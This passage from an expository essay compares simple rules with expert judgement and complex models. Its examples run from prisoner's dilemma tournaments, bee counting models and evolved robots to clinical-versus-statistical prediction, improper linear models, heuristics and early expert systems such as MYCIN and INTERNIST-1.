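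The mix of competing programs mattered more. Knight and colleagues found that the original entries were especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which is hard to displace while they make up most of the competition. The entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of their programs would have done substantially better than tit-for-tat against the first set of entries, but they had to play one another instead.

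Later researchers added strategies that a computer had trained for the game. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a large tournament, repeated 50,000 times, which tit-for-tat never won. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments of four types, with entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies. In the type most like Axelrod's, trained strategies took 10 of the top 15 places, and tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking.

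The trained strategies had an advantage because their designers had trained them against the same opponents in the same type of tournament. They are also non-deliberative. They include look-up tables, small neural networks and a 16-state finite state machine, none of which simulates future rounds before moving. The later tournaments therefore compare short rules that people wrote with somewhat longer ones that a computer worked out in advance, and they provide little evidence about how a player that looked ahead would do.

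### Counting with four neurons

Bees can learn to choose a card with two items over one with four. In one experiment, they also treated an empty card as having fewer items than the others, and the experimenters concluded that bees understand "less than" and "zero". Vasas and Chittka (2019), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, showed that a tiny circuit could do both tasks. It relies on the bee flying close to the card and passing over the items one at a time. The four artificial neurons work as follows:

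1. A brightness neuron responds whenever the view gets lighter or darker, as it does when the bee flies onto or off an item.
2. One memory neuron receives a strong signal from the first, so its activity is close to maximum after any recent change.
3. Another memory neuron receives a weak signal, so its activity builds up gradually with each change.
4. An evaluation neuron subtracts the gradual signal from the strong one, so its activity falls as the bee passes over more items.

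To choose a card with two items over one with four, the simulated bee leaves a card if the evaluation drops below about 0.8 and lands if it finishes scanning the card first. Given the visual input from a real bee's recorded flight, the model accepted and rejected the same cards as the bee. Nobody had recorded the flights in the experiment with empty cards, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal path over each item. The model's choices matched the bees' and became more accurate as the difference between the numbers grew. The bees had failed to choose an empty card over one with two items, and the model did better at this.

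A 1993 model of counting used 480 units, plus 50 for input, to estimate up to five items from a whole image. Vasas and Chittka's model needed only four neurons because the bee's flight path breaks the image into a sequence. Something outside those four neurons has to make the bee visit each item once and remember which ones it has visited. The count of four also leaves out the many smaller cells whose responses the brightness neuron adds up. Vasas and Chittka also chose the connection strengths themselves instead of having the model learn them.

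Here the insect's own movements simplify a complicated scene, whereas in Simon's example the beach made a simple ant's track look complicated. A model that judges each card separately can choose the smallest or largest of three numbers but not the middle one, and Vasas and Chittka predict that bees will also fail to choose the middle one.

### Finding a corner without a map

Psychologists study navigation by teaching an animal which corner of a rectangular box holds food, disorienting it and putting it back. In a plain box, the correct corner looks the same as the one diagonally opposite, and rats often go to the opposite one instead. A standard explanation is that the animal stores the shape of the box. *Reorientation without Representation*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by the psychologist Michael Dawson, describes robots that make the same mistake without storing any shape.

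In 1998, Henrik Lund and Orazio Miglino used a small wheeled robot with eight proximity sensors and two motors. A set of numbers controlled how strongly each sensor affected each motor. They tested many sets, kept the ones that brought the robot closest to a target corner, varied them slightly and repeated the process for 30 generations. From eight starting points, the final robot reached the target corner 41% of the time and the opposite corner another 41%, which is close to what rats do. Nothing distinguished the two corners, so even a robot with a perfect map would choose the correct one only half the time.

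When no wall is near, the robot curves gently to the left. This happens to bring it to a long wall from all eight starting points. It then turns left and follows the wall until it reaches a corner, which must be either the correct corner or the opposite one.

Dawson and his colleagues also built a LEGO robot with layers of reflexes in Brooks's style and light sensors that attracted it to bright corners. When they lit up the wrong corner, the robot's choices reflected the same mix of shape and light as animals' choices do. But similar choices don't prove that rats work this way. Dawson notes that animal studies rarely report the path taken to the corner, which is an important clue.

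### What happens on a different beach?

Lund and Miglino's robot does worse if the arena is even slightly larger or smaller, because the same gentle curve may no longer lead to a long wall. The evolved numbers work only because of the arena's dimensions, even though they do not describe the arena.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and shows that they depend on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's procedure, which lets traders keep replacing old bids and asks with new random ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this option and shows that budget limits are then not enough to make the market efficient. When traders can draw new prices, those that learn make the market slightly less efficient than random traders do, but without new draws they make it much more efficient.

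In the prisoner's dilemma, even a little noise lowers the scores of tit-for-tat players. If one of two players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident can leave both defecting every round for 1 point each.

Always defecting is an even simpler rule than tit-for-tat, and it does better in shorter games. Glynatsi and Knight ran four types of tournament, and in one of them each game had a random chance of ending after every turn. Always defecting had the second-best typical rank of all 195 strategies in that type. In about half of these tournaments, the average game would have lasted less than two turns, so reputation had hardly any time to matter. Defectors no longer dominated the top places when the chance of ending was below one in ten.

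Changing a tournament's entry rules can affect the results as much as changing the game. A 2004 tournament allowed multiple entries, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs. The programs recognised one another through their moves, and most of them lowered their own scores to help a chosen few. Three of the team's programs took the top places. Each program could still be a short set of rules, but people had thought cleverly about the tournament beforehand.

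These results are compatible with Simon's claim about the ant, but they weaken the inference that people are simple because a simple system matched them here. Human traders get the same help from the auction's rules as random ones do. An efficient market is therefore poor evidence of human skill, and producing one doesn't show that a program can do whatever else traders do. A better test is to change the surroundings for both people and programs and see which adjust.

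A simple system can sometimes pass that test with more preparation. In 2002, Stefano Nolfi evolved robots for 500 generations in rectangular arenas of different sizes. The robots first head into a corner, then turn so that a wall at about 45 degrees on their left must be a long one. They follow it to one of the two plausible corners, whatever the arena's dimensions. They still use no map, but finding this rule took nearly 17 times as many generations.

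## When do simple formulas predict as well as experts?

A market of random traders can be efficient even if none of the traders is skilled. Prediction lets us compare a simple system with a skilled person more directly, because both can judge the same cases and we can later check which was right more often.

In what psychologists call clinical prediction, a person thinks over the evidence, often with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as a formula or table turns the evidence into a prediction, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Applying the procedure takes no deliberation, though the people who built it usually deliberated.

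### The record so far

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*) dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts were favourable for each of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

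In 1943, Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were worse at predicting men's.

The psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 such comparisons for his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later reported that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove and his colleagues then collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the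 two were roughly tied in the other 64.

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000. They reported that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

About half the studies were therefore ties, which is enough to show that a formula can match an expert, usually at a lower cost. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The ties also mean that experts often predicted as well as the formula, so the studies don't show that expert judgement was worthless. But most studies gave the experts more information than the formula, and none gave the formula more.

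Experience and training made little difference to how well the experts predicted. This may be because practice builds good intuition only when events follow regular patterns and feedback is clear. A parole board, for example, may wait years to learn how a case turned out, and it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done if released.

### A formula copied from the expert

These formulas were usually built from known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula built only from an expert's judgements could predict better than that expert. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

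For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and these formulas with the patients' actual diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

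A copy can beat the original because it is consistent. As Goldberg points out, people get bored, tired and distracted, and may judge the same patient differently on different days. His figures let us separate the costs and benefits of departing from the formula:

1. If the psychologists had always applied their own average weights, they would have reached a correlation of about 0.31.
2. Their departures from those weights reduced this to about 0.24.
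3. Some of the departures picked up something real that a weighted sum misses, which restored 0.04 or 0.05 and left them at 0.28.

So the psychologists did have some insight that the formula lacked, but it was worth less than their inconsistency cost them.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the inconsistency. The average reached 0.35, better than the typical copy, but it requires 29 people to judge every patient. A copy of the group's average judgement did no better. Another of Goldberg's formulas, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist.

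### Why the weights hardly matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports that he and Bernard Corrigan chose weights at random, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set. The random weights did about as well as the copies, which counts against the idea that the copies worked because they captured each expert's sense of what mattered most. Dawes had already claimed, in the subtitle of *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), that random models were superior to real judges.

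Giving every cue the same weight worked even better. The table shows average correlations with the outcome for four of the comparisons in the 1979 paper. "Fitted weights" are the ones that best reproduce known outcomes in one group of cases and are then used to predict new cases.

| Outcome and judges | Judges | Copies | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
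| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings, an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so we shouldn't lean on it heavily.

An example shows why equal weights do so well. Suppose four cues have correlations of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome, and every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.2. We first standardise the cues, which means rescaling them to have the same average and spread, so that a test score in the hundreds doesn't far outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4.

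If we simply add the cues, the correlation of the total with the outcome is

*r* = (sum of the cues' correlations with the outcome) ÷ √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*c*)

where *M* is the number of cues and *c* is their average correlation with one another. Here that is 1.2 ÷ √(4 + 12 × 0.2), or 0.47. The best possible weights are in the ratio 5:3:3:1, and they give a correlation of 0.50. Counting the strongest cue five times as heavily as the weakest therefore gains only 0.03.

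| Weights on the four cues | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 3, 1 (the best weights) | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 (the best weights reversed) | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (the strongest cue alone) | 0.40 |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 (the strongest cue in the wrong direction) | 0.20 |

Totals computed with equal weights and with the best weights have a correlation of 0.95, so they rank people in nearly the same order. Even assigning the best weights in reverse order lowers the correlation by only 0.10. Getting the direction of one important cue wrong lowers it far more, but experts seldom make that mistake.

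Equal weights don't always work well. If four cues are unrelated to each other, and one has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome while the other three have correlations of 0.1, equal weights give 0.45 and the best weights give 0.62. The strong cue alone gives 0.6, so adding the others equally makes the prediction worse. Equal weights do best when the cues overlap and none is much stronger than the rest. In Grove and Meehl's collection, fitted weights had the best record overall. Unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, perhaps partly because raw scores put the cues on different scales.

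Dawes also tried a simple formula on marriages, subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. In a second group, of 27 people, it correlated 0.40 with happiness. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises anyone trying this to ask about the relationship before counting, because one woman decided to file for divorce after seeing her totals.

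### Why fitting can make predictions worse

In three rows of the first table, fitted weights do worse than equal ones. Fitted weights are the best only for the cases used to fit them, and some of the apparent patterns in those cases are due to chance.

The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of squared bias, variance, and noise in the outcome that no method can remove. Bias is the error that would remain if we could average the predictions from many different samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Collins explains in *Model complexity* that equal weights are biased because the cues are not equally important, but they have less variance than fitted weights. With few cases, fitted weights add more error through variance than they remove by reducing bias.

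For the four cues above, by a standard approximation, predictions using weights fitted to 20 cases would have a correlation of about 0.40 with the outcome in new cases, no better than the strongest cue alone. Fitted weights would need about 80 cases to match the 0.47 correlation of equal weights, and with 200 cases they would reach 0.49.

That break-even point is about 20 cases per cue, and Dawes gives 15 or 20 as a general guide. His examples mostly follow it. Fitted weights did much better for the psychiatric diagnosis, with 861 patients and 11 cues, but worse for the student grades, with only 90 students and 10 cues. The staff ratings fit the guide less well, because fitted weights did much worse there even though the half of the sample used for fitting had about 18 students per cue.

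### One good reason

If adding cues without weighing them can work, perhaps we can also stop looking after the first useful one. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and his colleagues tested a heuristic called Take the Best. A heuristic is a rule that ignores some of the available information and doesn't guarantee the best answer. To judge which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, for example, it works like this:

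1. Rank the cues by how often each one has pointed to the right answer in the past.
2. Compare the two schools on the first cue, which might be attendance.
3. If they differ, choose the school that this cue points to and stop.
4. If they don't differ, go on to the next cue.

Collins describes a comparison of regression, the usual way of fitting weights, with simple heuristics, including Take the Best and equal weighting. It covered 20 datasets on subjects from school dropout to the fertility of fish. Regression did slightly better on the cases used for fitting, with 77% of pairs correct against 75% for Take the Best. On new cases, Take the Best got 71%, equal weighting 69% and regression 68%. Take the Best looked at an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while equal weighting and regression used all the available cues, an average of 7.7.

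The margin is small, considering that guessing would get 50%. Still, the heuristic lost no accuracy by ignoring two-thirds of the information. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) explain why with an even shorter rule, which counts a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Such a rule is likely to be quite biased, but it has only one number to estimate, so chance patterns in the data have little effect on it.

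Choosing the right rule still takes knowledge. Collins's *The power of heuristics* quotes Gigerenzer as saying that only some simple heuristics do well in any given environment. Someone who picks the right heuristic for a business may be relying on years of experience in that business, much as Brooks's robots relied on their designers' study of the building.

The computer scientist Robert Holte found a similar result in machine learning. His program, 1R, makes one rule for each attribute and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes. Each rule predicts the most common outcome for each value of its attribute. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) reports that on most of the data sets he studied, the best such rule was as accurate as the rules produced by most learning systems. Across 16 data sets, 1R was usually only a few percentage points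 less accurate than C4, a leading program that built trees of questions.

On a data set of chess endings, however, 1R got about two-thirds of positions right and C4 nearly all of them. We learn little from one square of a chessboard unless we know what stands on the others. Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995), in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, extended the program to handle attributes that seem irrelevant alone but matter a great deal in combination. They say that most practical learning programs often dismiss such attributes. Holte's result may therefore reflect the data sets researchers were using as much as the power of one-attribute rules.

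### What the experts still do

People chose the cues that the formulas in these contests used. In Dawes's view, people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

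A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found the same thing with even less objective evidence. Wittman's scale added up 30 items from case histories and psychiatric examinations, some of which were highly subjective judgements of a patient's character. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who later went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists, judging at a conference before treatment began, identified 52%.

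So a formula may do the last step of a diagnosis better than the doctor and still depend on the doctor for everything before it. As with the taxi dispatcher, the formula does one task, not the whole job. Rule-based medical programs were designed to do more of the reasoning, but their knowledge also came from specialists.

Meehl himself raised a different difficulty, which is that no formula can list every rare fact that should override its prediction, whereas a person can recognise such a fact at once. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, we should ignore the formula.

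Grove and Meehl reply that if experts were good at spotting such exceptions, they would have beaten the formulas more often. If an expert overrules a formula in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 12 of those 20, the formula is right in the other 8 and the expert finishes four cases ahead. Experts in the studies seldom finished ahead, so when they disagreed with the formula, they must have been wrong at least about as often as they were right.

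But as Grove and Meehl also note, not every disagreement is a deliberate exception. Suppose 4 of the 20 disagreements are real broken legs, and the expert gets 3 of them right. The other 16 come from the expert's inconsistency, and the expert gets 6 of those right. The expert then loses to the formula by 9 to 11, even though the deliberate exceptions were worth making. It would then be sensible to follow the formula and overrule it only for a fact as plain as a hip cast. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether experts could do this well.

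### When nobody predicts well

A dean once complained to Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings was no great improvement on a committee with 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in those ratings and the committee for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable at all.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested this with data on 4,242 American families. The data ran from a child's birth to age nine and included nearly 13,000 variables. Researchers in 160 teams used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Each team could use any method, and the organisers withheld some of the outcomes to check the predictions.

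The best entries accounted for about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, three about the mother and one about the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The teams tended to make poor predictions for the same families, whatever method they used. Either the important facts weren't in the data or later events mattered more.

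Courts also estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score, on the records of about 7,000 defendants in Florida. COMPAS was correct for about 65% of them, and a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was correct for about 67%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%.

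News reports contrasted the two cues with the 137 questions in the COMPAS system, but the company replied that its risk score uses only six of them. Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of defendants to people they recruited online. These people were right about 62% of the time individually and 67% when 20 of them voted. The people, COMPAS and the two-cue formula were all similarly accurate, so the formula may match COMPAS more because reoffending is hard to predict than because the formula is especially good.

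Matching an expert may therefore be a low standard. *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* found that the odds of suicide were about 4.8 times as high for patients in high-risk categories as for others, and that these categories had not become more predictive over time. If 1 in 200 lower-risk patients died by suicide, about 1 in 42 high-risk patients would, so predicting suicide for everyone in the high-risk group would be wrong for nearly 98% of them.

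### When complex models win

Weighted sums work best when a higher value of each cue points toward the same outcome, whatever the other cues are. Better grades, for example, usually make success in graduate school more likely, whatever the test score. But suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on only when one switch is up and the other is down. A weighted sum of the switch positions can't capture this pattern, because the effect of flipping one switch depends on the position of the other.

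In a picture, what one dot indicates often depends on the dots around it. A dark dot in the middle of an image, for example, could belong to almost any handwritten digit. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a simple linear classifier misread about 12% of handwritten digits, while their neural network misread fewer than 1%. Both models had 60,000 labelled examples to learn from, enough that the network's extra variance did not outweigh the benefit of its complexity.

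Many newer comparisons fall between student grades and handwriting. Researchers often include a baseline, a deliberately simple method that a complex one ought to beat but sometimes doesn't. In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared transformers with a one-layer linear model that forecast electricity use, traffic and other series from their recent values. The linear model was more accurate on all nine data sets. Better transformer designs overtook it within about a year, so its advantage mostly reflected weaknesses in the earlier designs.

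In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models that predict how changing the activity of two genes at once affects a cell. Five were large models pretrained on data from many cells. None did better than adding the effects of changing each gene separately, even though addition can't predict interactions between the genes.

Large networks have recently done much better on ordinary tables of data. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the missing ones in a forward pass, without fitting new weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN is far from simple, but it learned from other tables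 what patterns to expect, so it can predict well despite the shortage of cases that made equal weights attractive.

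## What did expert systems achieve with hand-written rules?

Formulas usually took over only the last step of a judgement. From the 1960s, researchers built expert systems to also take over some of the earlier steps. Several did about as well as specialists in tests, but hardly any replaced a specialist.

The best-known example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. It had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, often with important facts missing.

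### From a rule to a question

In plain English, one MYCIN rule is roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. By the late 1970s the program had about 500 rules.

MYCIN applied them by backward chaining, which means starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the facts that would support it:

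1. The program takes a goal, such as identifying the organism, and finds every rule with a conclusion that bears on it.
2. It checks the conditions of each rule. If other rules could establish a condition, checking it becomes a new goal, and the program works back from there.
3. If no rule can settle a condition, or a laboratory would normally report it, the program asks the doctor.
4. If the conditions hold, the program adds the rule's support to the conclusion and goes on to the next rule.

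MYCIN therefore asks the doctor only questions that some rule needs answered, and the doctor can ask to see which rule prompted a question. The session in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions, including what to do when the doctor isn't certain of an answer.

The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For example, if a second rule gives 0.5 for *Bacteroides* because of where the infection probably entered the body, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The second rule adds only half of the remaining 0.4, so the total can approach 1 but never pass it. The order of the rules makes no difference. A rule counts for less if its conditions are uncertain.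 If the first rule's weakest condition had a certainty of 0.8, the rule would contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

This arithmetic treats the two rules as separate evidence, so 0.8 is too high if both respond to the same underlying fact. But the exact numbers mattered less than one might expect. William Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked on MYCIN, rounded its certainty factors to see when the advice would change. Even when they allowed only the values 0, one third, two thirds and 1, the program named the same organisms and drugs in five of ten test cases. As with the weights in a formula, most of the useful knowledge was in which facts counted and whether they counted for or against a conclusion.

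MYCIN deliberates in a limited sense. It works through intermediate conclusions, considers several possible organisms and compares drugs before recommending any. But it has no way to evaluate its own rules or simulate how a patient would respond to a treatment. Its success is therefore evidence that a short reasoning procedure can perform well when it has a lot of knowledge to draw on, but not that diagnosis needs no deliberation.

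### MYCIN against the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a doctor training in that specialty, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed each one or that one of the prescribers was a program.

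| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of the raters (at least five of the eight), out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctor training in the specialty | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
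| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists. The raters also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

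The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but partly by prescribing more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the program's knowledge of meningitis, which was more comprehensive than most doctors'. Once somebody has entered a rare disease, it also stays in the program. For example, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis, and five of the seven treatments that failed to cover an organism were for a single case of that disease.

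### Molecules and computer orders

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules. A chemist supplied a molecule's formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. The program could generate every structure consistent with the formula, but it used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to decide which ones to leave out. It then predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and compared it with the measured one.

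DENDRAL needed rules because the number of ways to arrange a molecule's atoms grows so quickly. A simple amine, a type of nitrogen compound, with 20 carbon atoms has 14,715,813 possible arrangements. With a second kind of measurement, the program could sometimes cut such a list to a handful. Its developers reported that it matched expert chemists on a few families of compounds, though not in chemistry generally. DENDRAL generates and tests alternatives, so it deliberates more than MYCIN.

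John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON to configure computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The company sold computers in so many combinations that staff had to check each order for missing parts and work out where every component and cable should go. In McDermott's account, the program usually has enough information at each step to recognise what to do next, so it searches very little and seldom has to undo anything. Configuring a computer this way resembles Kirsh's jigsaw, in which a correctly placed piece never causes trouble later.

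Digital started using XCON in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95% to 98%, and the company estimated that it saved $25 million a year. These figures are the company's own and don't come from a blinded trial, but they do show that people relied on a rule-based program for ordinary work year after year, which the MYCIN study couldn't show.

### The whole of internal medicine

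INTERNIST-1 covered far more diseases than MYCIN. Computer scientist Harry Pople and Jack Myers, a highly respected American diagnostician, developed it at the University of Pittsburgh. It contained more than 500 disease profiles, each listing the findings that can occur with that disease. Each finding had two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it.

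The scoring is simple enough to do by hand. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a history of alcoholism and spider-like blood vessels on the skin add 10 points each, and jaundice and red palms add 4 each, for a total of 28. If the patient has a normal appetite, the score drops by 15, because most people with the disease lose their appetite. A moderately important symptom that the disease can't explain lowers it by another 10, leaving a score of 3.

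The total matters less than the lead over rival diagnoses. The program treats two diseases as rivals if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. It accepts the leading disease once it is 90 points ahead of its nearest rival. Until then it asks more questions, and the scores determine which kind:

- If the leader is 46 to 89 points ahead, the program asks about findings that would confirm it.
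- If two to four diseases, including the leader, are within 45 points of one another, it asks about findings that would separate them.
- If there are five or more, it asks about findings that nearly all patients with those diseases have, since a "no" can eliminate some of them.

This is deliberation by any ordinary standard, although a few lines of arithmetic control it.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Together the cases had 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, doctors at the hospital that treated the patients got 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The program named 11 diseases that the patients didn't have, compared with 13 for each of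 the other two groups.

But the researchers chose those 19 cases from 42, rejecting the rest because the program's knowledge lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. The program covered an estimated 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75% coverage, the chance that it covers all three diagnoses of a patient who has three is about 0.75³, or 42%. So the program came close to the hospital's doctors on cases whose major diagnoses it covered, but it could not have found every major diagnosis in more than half of the original 42.

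INTERNIST-1 also made systematic mistakes because it couldn't represent the order in which symptoms appeared and could represent little about where in the body a problem lay. In one case it couldn't tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis. It also counted some evidence twice. A patient with a raised level of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually has bilirubin in the urine as well, but the program scored these as two separate clues. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

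### A program that moved to another hospital

At about the same time, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds were using probabilities to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Their program used counts from earlier patients, rather than if-then rules, to work out how likely each disease was. For example, if appendicitis and harmless pain are equally common, and a sign occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis but 20% of the others, a patient with that sign has a 75% chance of appendicitis. The program repeated this kind of calculation for each finding.

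In 1971 the team tried the program on 304 patients as they arrived at the hospital. It gave the correct diagnosis for 91.8% of them, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right 79.6% of the time. The registrars, whose examinations supplied the program's data, were right 77% of the time. Following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, while the surgeons performed more than 20. The program covered only seven categories of disease, so it could not correctly diagnose eight patients with other conditions, and the researchers counted all eight as errors.

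The program had beaten senior doctors at one hospital, but it did worse than ordinary practice at others. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. He concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The counts may not have suited the new patients, or doctors elsewhere may have recorded signs differently.

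A larger trial had more encouraging results, but it tested whether the program helped doctors rather than how it compared with them. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared periods before and after eight centres installed the system, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half, though other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

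Much of the benefit may have come from the feedback. In an earlier study in Leeds, the doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while the system was in use and fell back towards its old level after the feedback stopped. That fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise depends on finding out promptly whether one was right.

### Why the specialists stayed

Feigenbaum called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts a bottleneck, and the history of INTERNIST-1 shows how severe it was. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls feeling as though he had been through a sort of psychoanalysis after Pople analysed his reasoning on dozens of cases. Colleagues nicknamed the project "Jack in the box".

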